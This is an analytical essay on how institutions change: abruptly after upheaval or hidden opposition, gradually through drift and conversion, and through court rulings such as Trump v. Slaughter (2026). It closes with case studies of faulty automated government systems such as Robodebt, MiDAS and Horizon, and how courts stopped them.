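The cases suggest that three things help upheaval produce lasting change: removing the old elite from power, having an outside authority enforce the new rules, and having a replacement ready. Two further cases allow a slightly better comparison.

Federal troops backed the reforms after the American Civil War, but most plantations stayed with their former owners, and the last troops stopped protecting Southern state governments in 1877. In Japan, the American occupation after 1945 oversaw a land reform that forced landlords to sell most of their rented land to the tenants who farmed it. The share of farmland under tenancy fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Japanese officials had been planning land reform before the occupation, and the new pattern of ownership lasted after it ended in 1952.

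| Case | Old elite | Outside enforcement | Replacement | Later fate of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | Lost its privileges, and a new elite grew up | French rule for about 19 years, then Prussia | French codes | Largely survived |
| Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel | Dynasties returned | French rule for about 6 years | French codes | Mostly reversed |
| American South | Kept most of its land | Federal troops for about 12 years | Constitutional amendments | Southern states undermined it for almost a century |
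| Japanese land reform | Lost most of its rented land | Occupation for about 7 years | Land reform law | Survived |

All four cases had a replacement ready, including the two in which the reform failed. Having one may be necessary for changing the rules, but it doesn't explain why some of the new rules lasted. The length of outside enforcement is also a poor guide, since seven years were enough in Japan but twelve were too few in the American South.

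The fate of the old elite matches the outcomes best. In the Rhineland and Japan, the reform took away much of the elite's power or property and created a group of people who would lose if the elite returned. An outside enforcer may then be needed only until those people can defend the new rules themselves. Where the old elite returned to office or kept its land, it could wait for the enforcer to leave. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of landowners who buy informal power would predict the same pattern.

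Four cases cannot establish this pattern, and choosing them with their outcomes already known carries the risk that Capoccia and Kelemen warn about. The cases also differ in many other ways, including the strength of the victors and the state of the economy. A proper test would begin with a full list of conquests and revolutions, including those after which the old rules came back, and record what happened to the elite before looking at how long the reforms lasted. China's experience shows that the researcher would also have to decide what counts as removing an elite, since parents can go on teaching their children after a government takes the family's land.

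## Long stability followed by sudden change

Institutions sometimes change abruptly without war or conquest. American policy on nuclear power reversed in about ten years, and most of the Communist governments of Eastern Europe lost power within a few months in 1989. In both cases, pressure had built for years while the institution looked secure. It can go unnoticed because officials are busy with other problems, or because people hide their opposition.

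### Limited attention and nuclear power

A cabinet or legislature can deal seriously with only a few problems at a time, so it leaves most subjects to specialists. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policy change on this limit in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They use the term "policy monopoly" for a small group that controls decisions on a subject, such as an agency, a legislative committee and the industry they oversee. The group depends on a widely accepted image of its subject, such as the idea that a new technology brings progress. As long as that image stays favourable, outsiders have little reason to interfere, and the specialists make only small adjustments.

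Critics who fail to persuade these specialists can take their case to another body with authority over the subject, such as a court or a rival committee. If that body acts, the publicity damages the old image and gives more bodies a reason to get involved. Policy may then change a great deal in a few years, until public attention moves on and a new group of specialists takes over. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern of long stability and rare, large changes "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from the study of fossils.

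Nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases. After the Second World War, Congress put atomic energy under one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and one joint committee of its own members. From 1954 the commission had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. When Baumgartner and Jones classified the titles of magazine articles about nuclear power, they found that most were favourable in the 1950s, but that unfavourable titles outnumbered favourable ones by the early 1970s. Some of the commission's scientists had publicly questioned its claims about radiation and reactor safety, which helped people fighting new plants near their homes.

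Other institutions then took up the issue. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and took away the joint committee's powers in 1977. Electricity companies later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978 and placed no new orders for about three decades. The orders had stopped before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the reversal.

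Another explanation is economic. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly while interest rates and construction costs rose, so companies would probably have cancelled many reactors even if the public had still admired them. Baumgartner and Jones could answer that new safety rules caused part of the extra cost. France also suffered from the oil crisis and responded by building many more reactors, under a centralised system that gave opponents few places to appeal. But France also had a stronger reason to build, because it had little domestic oil or coal. The American case shows how changes of image and decision-makers can reinforce each other, but not how much of the reversal they caused.

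### Testing the theory on budgets

Budgets allow a broader test, because governments set them every year for hundreds of programmes. By the central limit theorem, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, if officials adjusted spending smoothly in response to many independent signals, none of which dominated. Most changes would be moderate, and very large ones would hardly ever happen.

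Limited attention should produce a different pattern. Suppose the need for flood defences grows by €1 million a year. A government that keeps up raises spending by €1 million every year, while one that acts only when the shortfall reaches €10 million changes nothing for nine years and then raises spending by €10 million in the tenth. If many programmes work like this, a graph of their yearly changes will have a tall centre of changes near zero and "fat tails" of very large increases and cuts.

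Kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this shape. If *x* is a yearly change and *m* is the average change, then

*K* = mean of (*x* − *m*)⁴ / [mean of (*x* − *m*)²]²

Kurtosis gives large deviations far more weight than small ones because it raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width. Suppose that out of 100 budget lines, 49 rise by 1%, 49 fall by 1%, one rises by 20% and one falls by 20%. The standard deviation is about 3 percentage points and the kurtosis is about 40. In a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a change of 20 points or more would occur about once in 40 billion cases.

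Kurtosis is sensitive to single cases. Without the line that fell by 20%, it would rise from 40 to 62, even though the budget would contain fewer large changes. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which depends much less on a few extreme values and is about 0.12 for a normal distribution.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, examined budgets from several European and North American democracies. Under both parliamentary and presidential government, most annual changes were small, but very large changes were more common than a normal distribution would predict. This pattern was stronger for increases than for cuts in most countries, and weaker in local budgets than in national ones.

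This pattern fits the theory, but fat tails can also arise when nobody neglects a problem. Suppose changes follow a normal distribution within every programme, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in nine programmes out of ten and 10 points in the rest. The combined changes have a kurtosis of about 16, because steady programmes fill the centre and volatile ones fill the tails. Accounting changes that move spending from one budget line to another have a similar effect. The events that governments respond to may also be fat-tailed. A government that responded perfectly to every flood would still change its spending in bursts if most floods were minor and a few were catastrophic.

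One way to deal with the last problem is to compare institutions that face the same events. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) did this for the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions require more effort and agreement. For example, asking a question in parliament takes little effort, but passing a budget requires consent at many veto points. Since these institutions deal with the same country's problems, events alone are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the study compared counts of things like hearings with sums of money, which may vary differently for other reasons.

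Jones and his co-authors went further and argued that budget changes follow a power law, in which large changes become rarer at a fixed rate as their size increases. If the exponent is 2, for instance, changes above 20% are a quarter as common as changes above 10%. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, but other fat-tailed distributions can look almost straight too. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a later note of caution about such tests by Matthias Fatke and two members of the 2009 team, Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones. There is strong evidence that budgets change in bursts, but much weaker evidence that the bursts follow a single law or that limited attention is their main cause. A large cut also does not necessarily mean that a programme has ended.

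Later research on authoritarian governments suggests that information matters as well as the difficulty of reaching agreement. Kwan Nok Chan and Shuang Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, found that budget changes in China were more punctuated than in democracies, even though a dictator needs fewer people's consent and so might be expected to adjust spending more smoothly. They argue that rulers without a free press or competitive elections hear about problems late. Citizens may also have good reasons not to report problems to their rulers.

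### Hidden opposition

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions so often take everyone by surprise. The economist Timur Kuran defines this as publicly expressing a political preference that differs from the one you would express in a secret ballot. The Shah of Iran, for example, fled in January 1979. A CIA study had judged his position very secure in September 1977, and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, had privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest.

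In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards of supporting it against the psychological discomfort of supporting a side they privately oppose. The rewards, such as safety and good company, grow with the number of people already on that side. People ignore whether the government deserves to fall, because one person's support hardly affects the result.

Suppose that joining either side brings one point for every tenth of the population on that side. A committed opponent of the government loses 8 points by pretending to support it. If a share *S* of the population openly opposes the government, this person will join them when

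10*S* + 8 ≥ 10(1 − *S*), so *S* ≥ 0.1

This opponent will therefore speak out once 10% of the population has done so. A milder opponent, who loses only 4 points by pretending, waits until the share reaches 30%. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this tipping point a person's "threshold" and showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that the exact mix of thresholds can matter more than their average.

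His example was a potential riot among 100 people, but ten are enough to illustrate the idea. In the table, each person's threshold is the number of people who must already be protesting before that person joins.

| Group | Thresholds | Average | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

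In group A, one person protests alone because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. Group B differs only in that one person's threshold is 1 instead of 2. That person joins the first protester, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. In group C, almost everyone is much more willing to protest than in group B, yet the protest stops at one person. An observer who judged opinion by the size of the protest would rank the groups wrongly.

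This is why discontent is a poor predictor of revolution. As Bueno de Mesquita (2017) notes, the conditions scholars often identify as root causes are far more common than revolutions. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. In Kuran's model, growing anger can bring a revolution closer but cannot start one until something changes people's expectations or incentives.

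People in these examples follow their thresholds exactly, which makes a single gap decisive. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a small chance of acting too early or too late. If the share already taking part is *L*% and a person's threshold is *T*%, the probability of taking part is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where a smaller *m* means more randomness. Take Granovetter's crowd of 100 with one rioter, two people with a threshold of 2 and nobody with a threshold of 1. With *m* = 0.2, each of those two has a 45% chance of joining in the next round, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. The gap no longer reliably stops the riot.

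Macy and Evtushenko found that a little individual randomness made the group's outcome more predictable, especially in large groups. It could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. The size of a protest may therefore depend less on one person's temperament than the ten-person example suggests. But someone still has to act early by chance, and nobody can predict when that will happen.

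### Eastern Europe in 1989

In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85% of voters had supported its list of candidates in local elections. In March 1990, at the country's first free national election, the former ruling party won 16%. Hidden opposition explains only part of the gap, because the government had falsified the May count and some people changed their minds between the elections. But the May election was not really secret, since using a voting booth could arouse suspicion, and many people voted publicly for a government they would not have chosen.

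Events elsewhere in the region gave East Germans reason to think that opposition might succeed. As The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* recounts, large marches in Hungary in the spring encouraged negotiations with a reformist government, and in the summer the Polish opposition movement Solidarity won an election decisively. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. A week later, well over 100,000 marched. Each peaceful march showed people who had stayed at home that many others opposed the government and that joining them was becoming safer.

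The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November after a mistake. The party official Günter Schabowski told a press conference that new rules allowing travel to the West applied immediately, although the government had planned to introduce them the next day. Crowds went to the crossings, and the guards eventually let them through. The Soviet leadership seems to have been unprepared too. The New York Review of Books reports that the Politburo did not discuss Germany that day. Students in Prague began demonstrating just over a week later, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over by the end of the month.

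Kuran's theory fits East Germany and Czechoslovakia well, but Poland and Romania less well. Solidarity had around ten million members in 1981, before the Polish government banned it, so Poles' discontent was already public. In Romania, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, a spontaneous uprising began in Timişoara, but a group of officials and retired generals who had been plotting against the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu used it to take power.

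The main cause may have been a large change in Soviet policy. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms of 1968, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had made it clear that they would not do so again. In the threshold model, this lowers the danger of protest for everyone at once, which is a far larger change than moving one person's threshold from 2 to 1. Schabowski's mistake mattered because the governments of the region had already lost Soviet military protection. The mistake probably affected when and how the Wall opened more than whether East Germany would have to reform.

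Researchers can also easily explain too much with cascades. If a protest spreads, they can say that people's thresholds were close together, and if it fails, that there was a gap between them. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) traces the popular idea of "Twitter revolutions" in the Arab Spring back to Granovetter and Kuran, and argues that it leaves out important parts of their work. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to estimate people's private views and thresholds before a protest began. Asking them afterwards is less reliable, because people who supported the old government then have a reason to say they had always opposed it.

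The same problem arises in democracies, where people may hide their opposition to a policy or custom for fear of losing friends or a promotion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein says people have told him they never liked diversity, equity and inclusion programmes but only recently felt able to say so. They may have been hiding their views earlier, but they may also have changed their minds or been telling him what had become acceptable to say.

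### Quiet years as evidence

An institution that faces no open opposition may be popular, or it may be one small shock away from collapse. Kuran proposes a measure of "revolutionary potential" to separate these cases. It takes the share of the population that would end up openly opposing the government and subtracts the share that must seem to oppose it before a cascade can start. Imagine three countries in which nobody openly opposes the government:

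| Country | Visible opposition needed to start a cascade | Opposition after the cascade | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No cascade possible | 0% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| C | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

The three countries look the same from outside, but a revolution is impossible in one and fairly easy to start in another. Nobody can calculate these figures for a real country without knowing what people privately think.

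Quiet years are some evidence of durability, but less than one might expect. Suppose an institution is equally likely to be solid or fragile. A solid institution will not collapse, while a fragile one will collapse at the first serious trigger, which arrives on average once every twenty years. A fragile institution has a 61% chance of getting through ten years without a trigger, so ten quiet years lower the probability that the institution is fragile only from 50% to 38%. Fifty quiet years would lower it to about 8%, provided that hidden pressure had not been growing in the meantime, as it had in the nuclear and East German cases.

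Predicting the date is harder still. Even if we knew that the institution was fragile, it would have a one-in-ten chance of collapsing within about two years and a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than 46. A forecaster who predicted every January that it would survive the year would be right about 95% of the time, so a long run of correct forecasts would be weak evidence that the forecaster understood the institution.

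Some warning signs are visible before a collapse. The tone of magazine articles on nuclear power changed years before reactor orders stopped, so following public debate would have been more informative than counting new reactors. Hidden opposition is harder to detect because people are afraid to reveal it. Secret ballots and anonymous surveys can help if people trust them. In Poland's June 1989 election, Solidarity was allowed to compete freely for all 100 seats in the upper house and won 99. The Communist leaders who had agreed to the election had expected to do much better.

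## Gradual change under stable rules

The Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within months, but an institution can change just as much over decades without a crisis. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005) that this happens often, and listed the patterns such change tends to follow. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) explains when each pattern is likely. Collier and Munck report that scholars who study slow change think research on critical junctures relies too heavily on outside shocks.

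Mahoney and Thelen trace much of this change to the gap between a rule and how it is applied. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case, and the people who apply it are often not the ones who wrote it. In 1964, for example, the US Congress created a commission to enforce equal opportunity in employment, but a political compromise left its powers weak. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. In Mahoney and Thelen's view, this produced one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world. In 1972 Congress also gave the commission the power to sue employers, so reinterpretation was not the only cause.

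### Four kinds of gradual change

Displacement means that new rules replace old ones. This can happen overnight in a revolution, or slowly as people leave an old system for a rival one, as they did when markets spread in China. From the mid-1980s, Chinese state factories had to deliver a fixed quota at a planned price and could sell anything above it at market prices. Suppose a factory at first produces only its quota of 100 tonnes, and the quota stays the same while output grows by 10% a year. The plan covers about half of the factory's output after seven years and 15% after twenty, by which point abolishing the quota would change little.

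Layering adds new rules to old ones. When the Labour Party was founded in 1900, it wanted to abolish Britain's House of Lords, whose members mostly inherited their seats, but it never did. In 1958 a Conservative government began adding members appointed for life, and about four decades later a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members. Mahoney and Thelen note that the chamber has since become a significant defender of civil liberties.

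Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. If a rural and an urban district each have 100,000 voters and one seat, their votes count equally. If the urban district then grows to 300,000 voters under the same electoral law, a rural vote counts three times as much as an urban one. As Japan's population moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party avoided giving the cities a fair share of seats in parliament, which helped it stay in power.

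In conversion, the text of a rule also stays the same, but people deliberately put the rule to a new use. In the early 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws, which were meant to strengthen trade unions by giving workers more say in their workplaces. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up forms of representation within each firm that competed with the unions and weakened them further.

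### Vetoes and room for interpretation

In Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, the likely kind of change depends on whether a rule's defenders can block changes to it and on how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have a strong veto | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders have a weak veto | Displacement | Conversion |

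If defenders have a weak veto and the rule is precise, opponents have little to gain from reinterpreting it and can try to replace it outright. If the rule is vague, reinterpretation may be easier. The US Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce "among the several states", and supporters of labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s relied on broad readings of this clause. From the 1990s, the Supreme Court used narrower readings to limit what Congress could do.

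A strong veto makes both routes harder, so opponents look for changes that the defenders can't block. Social Democrats in Europe have stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones, which conservatives hope will gradually become more important. Where enforcement is loose, opponents may only have to let it weaken. In Kenya, politicians who might have stopped fraudsters from selling fake land documents neglected the problem and offered to protect people's property in return for political support.

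The scheme is less convincing for rules that set a fixed sum. A minimum wage of $7.25 an hour leaves almost no room for interpretation, so the table predicts layering, but the wage drifts because inflation erodes its value every year. This kind of drift requires only that circumstances change and that somebody can block an update.

### Drift as a strategy

Jacob Hacker examined such changes in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). Earlier research had found that American social programmes mostly survived attempts to cut them. Hacker agreed but argued that the programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Many working Americans, for instance, depended on health insurance that employers offered voluntarily. When employers cut back, more people lost protection even if no government programme had become less generous.

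Some of this was unintended, but Hacker thought opponents of the welfare state also used drift deliberately. Repealing a popular programme is difficult and attracts blame, but blocking an extension takes only a veto. President Clinton's plan for universal health coverage failed in Congress in 1994, which left the existing arrangements in place as they became less adequate.

Suppose a law sets a weekly benefit of €100 and prices rise by 3% a year. One party wants the benefit to be worth only €60 in today's money. It controls one of two chambers, so it can't pass a cut, but it can block every increase. After about 17 years the benefit will be worth what the party wanted. If the law had tied the benefit to prices, the party would have needed a majority in both chambers to get the same result.

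U.S. Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975, but the federal minimum wage rises only when Congress passes a law. It stayed at $7.25 from July 2009 until at least the middle of 2025. Prices rose by about half over that period, which reduced its buying power to about $4.85 in 2009 dollars. The veto points in Congress therefore helped protect the value of the pension while allowing the minimum wage to lose a third of its value. Many states responded by setting higher minimum wages, which is a form of layering.

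A failed update doesn't prove that anyone wanted the decline. A legislator may vote against a higher benefit because the proposal is badly drafted or too expensive. To show that drift was a strategy, a researcher needs evidence that a workable update was available and that those who blocked it wanted, or at least accepted, the consequences.

### Telling the types apart

Rocco and Thurston (2013) argue in *From metaphors to measures* that research on gradual change lacked clear indicators for distinguishing drift, conversion and layering. Two researchers could therefore study the same events and classify them differently. Rocco and Thurston propose observable indicators for several of these processes and check them against existing studies of political economy.

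Mahoney and Thelen's definitions also imply what a researcher should look for:

| Type | Text of the old rule | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Repealed or abandoned | People now follow a competing rule |
| Layering | Mostly intact, with additions | The additions change how the original rule works |
| Drift | Unchanged | Circumstances changed and nobody adapted the rule |
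| Conversion | Unchanged | People began to apply the rule for a different purpose |

Drift and conversion are the hardest to separate because the text of the rules stays the same in both. Suppose safety inspectors make 100 visits a year to 1,000 factories, so they see each factory once every ten years. If the number of factories doubles but the number of visits stays the same, the interval becomes twenty years through drift. If instead a new director who dislikes regulation deliberately halves the visits, the interval also becomes twenty years, but through conversion. A researcher who knew only the interval could not tell which had happened. Mahoney and Thelen use workplace safety as an example of drift, although they attribute the differences in enforcement to successive presidents, who may have intended them.

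Observers can also mistake compliance for support, because some opponents of an institution follow its rules while they prepare to replace it. Under Brazil's military dictatorship, supporters of a universal health system run by local governments worked inside the existing institutions and built parts of their alternative before democracy returned.

Even with good indicators, a researcher who looks only for gradual change will tend to find it, since hardly any rule has exactly the same effect for fifty years. In a related criticism, Capoccia (2016) argues in *When Do Institutions “Bite”?* that theories of gradual change explain how people renegotiate institutions but don't adequately explain how institutions themselves affect the outcome, including when they are likely to resist change from below. Here too, researchers would need to count near misses, such as failed attempts at conversion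 or layering.

### The president's power to dismiss regulators

An American rule limiting the president's power to dismiss officials changed slowly for decades before it ended abruptly. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it sought to give the commission some independence from the White House by allowing the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1926 the Supreme Court cast doubt on such limits by ruling, in a case about an Oregon postmaster, that the president could dismiss executive officers at will.

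President Franklin Roosevelt tested the FTC's protection when he dismissed William Humphrey, a commissioner appointed by his Republican predecessor, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC worked mainly like a court or a legislature, so the president did not have to control it.

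Courts at first applied this precedent broadly to boards that Congress wanted to keep independent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Meanwhile, Congress expanded the duties of the FTC, which now enforces about 80 statutes, makes rules with the force of law and can sue companies in federal court. The wording of the removal protection stayed the same, but the agency it insulated from the president became much more powerful.

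The Supreme Court then narrowed the precedent without overturning it. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers, even as they stood in 1935, would now count as executive to at least some degree. In 2010 it refused to allow two layers of protection, in which officials who were hard to dismiss could dismiss their subordinates only for cause. In 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts described the 1935 ruling as covering only multimember agencies without substantial executive power. Neither the 2010 nor the 2020 decision removed FTC members' protection from dismissal.

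In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026). The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its members at will, and that the limit Congress set on removals in 1914 violates the separation of powers. It added that "if anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

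In its ruling, the majority declined to define the limits of executive power. It said that some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may fall outside the general rule, and it left open whether Congress may protect the judges of certain specialised courts. In a separate case, the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, Michigan Public reports.

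Congress layered new powers onto the FTC, while the Court first read its own precedent more narrowly, which resembled conversion, and then displaced it in 2026. Defenders of the protection had a strong veto in Congress, because repealing it required a new law. But they had no veto over the Court, and Congress can't reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute. An agency's founders may therefore protect it well against future legislators but not against future judges.

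The majority's history of the precedent calls for some caution, because a ruling is easier to overturn if later cases can be shown to have weakened it already. The dissenting justices disputed part of this history, saying that the 1988 decision had applied and expanded the precedent. But the Congressional Research Service also describes a gradual narrowing, so the general direction is not in doubt.

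A survival study that recorded only whether the precedent was in force would show no change for 91 years and then a sudden end. The decisions that narrowed it in 2010 and 2020 gave an earlier warning, but it is hard to judge from one case how reliable such warnings are. New justices might have overturned the precedent even if their predecessors had never narrowed it. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the lifespans of narrowed precedents with those of similar precedents that the Court left alone.

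## How long faulty automated government systems ran and what stopped them

The Supreme Court took 91 years to abandon its precedent on the FTC. Courts have also ended several automated government systems that harmed many people, usually much sooner. These systems are the closest direct evidence on objectives embedded in AI.

### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

From July 2015 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that began in 2022. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

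Averaging annual income across fortnights works only if someone earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, loses her job, and claims A$500 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full A$500. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would cut the benefit to A$50. She therefore appears to owe A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total.

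Staff had used averaging before, but they usually sought pay records from employers first. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way might be unlawful. From December 2016, newspapers reported wrong debts, and in 2017 members of an appeals tribunal began to reject debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal or change its method, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each decision cancelled only one debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reviewed the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the Royal Commission later criticised the Ombudsman's office.

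Two women then challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service. The department reduced the first woman's debt to zero, which left the court little to decide, but the second case went ahead. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone and, days later, conceded that the second woman's debt was invalid. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

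The US state of Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to compare claimants' reports with employers' records. If an employer had reported only quarterly wages, the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. When the records didn't match, the system sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount.

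Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015 and that 93% of the findings the state had then reviewed were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went on to examine about 28,000 cases, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If 47.5% of the 28,000 findings and 93% of the rest were wrong, the total would be about 37,000, close to Bridge Michigan's figure of 40,000 people.

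In a later count, 85% of the findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which an employee took some part. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, although staff might also have received easier cases. But it still gave claimants little protection, since almost half of the findings involving an employee were wrong.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings. In 2016, the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). This partly explains why there were few early appeals.

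### Strict recovery in the Netherlands

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and later had to prove their costs, including the part they paid themselves. If they could not prove all of them, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and lacked proof of €200 in costs might have to repay all €10,000. The benefit was supposed to help parents afford to work, so reclaiming it this way was a severe case of what Merton called the displacement of goals.

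From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model to choose applications for closer checks, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. The officials who checked the applications did not learn why one had scored highly. The model did not set the repayment rule, so replacing it with random selection would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it for the families selected.

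In March 2017, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers set the advice aside. The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same group that August, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story with help from a few members of parliament. The country's highest administrative court had upheld strict recovery for years, but in October 2019 it allowed the authority to take account of parents' circumstances. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

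### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Its objective, to record each branch's sales and cash, was reasonable, but bugs sometimes made it report shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made subpostmasters, who ran the branches, repay these shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The official inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted, according to The Independent.

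The Post Office's belief in Horizon made the system's errors hard to expose. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters could not see the records they needed to prove a fault. Some pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. Each repayment or guilty plea could look like further proof that the accounts were right. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, found that senior staff knew Horizon had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025). He also found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

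An expert in a civil case had criticised Horizon by 2004, and *Computer Weekly* published several subpostmasters' stories in 2009. Independent investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects in 2013, and the Post Office later ended their contract. A High Court case brought by 555 subpostmasters changed the outcome. In December 2019 the judge ruled that earlier versions of Horizon had contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, which helps explain why nobody had brought such a case sooner.

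### The French score in 2026

France's family-benefits fund, Cnaf, was still using its risk score in April 2026, according to its *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026). La Quadrature du Net says the fund analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates 13 million scores a month. La Quadrature's case had been before the Conseil d'État since October 2024, and the group expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

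There were warnings long before the lawsuit. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Viva Magazine that a 2016 study by the sociologist Vincent Dubois, carried out with the fund, had already shown which groups it was checking most. According to minutes published by Cnaf, the Council of Europe has encouraged governments to abandon such targeting since 2017. In February 2023, the deputy Saintoul sent the responsible minister a written question about the score (*Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF*) and received a reply in October. In an opinion for the court, France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, found that a presumption of indirect discrimination seemed to be established, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*.

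Clubic reports that the model introduced in January 2026 leaves out disability benefits, because they were too weakly related to actual overpayments, but that receiving the minimum-income benefit still raises a household's score. The change of model complicates the lawsuit. In a brief to the court, La Quadrature du Net (2026) says it had asked for the code of the previous model, which was in use when the decision it is challenging was made, and had not yet received an answer.

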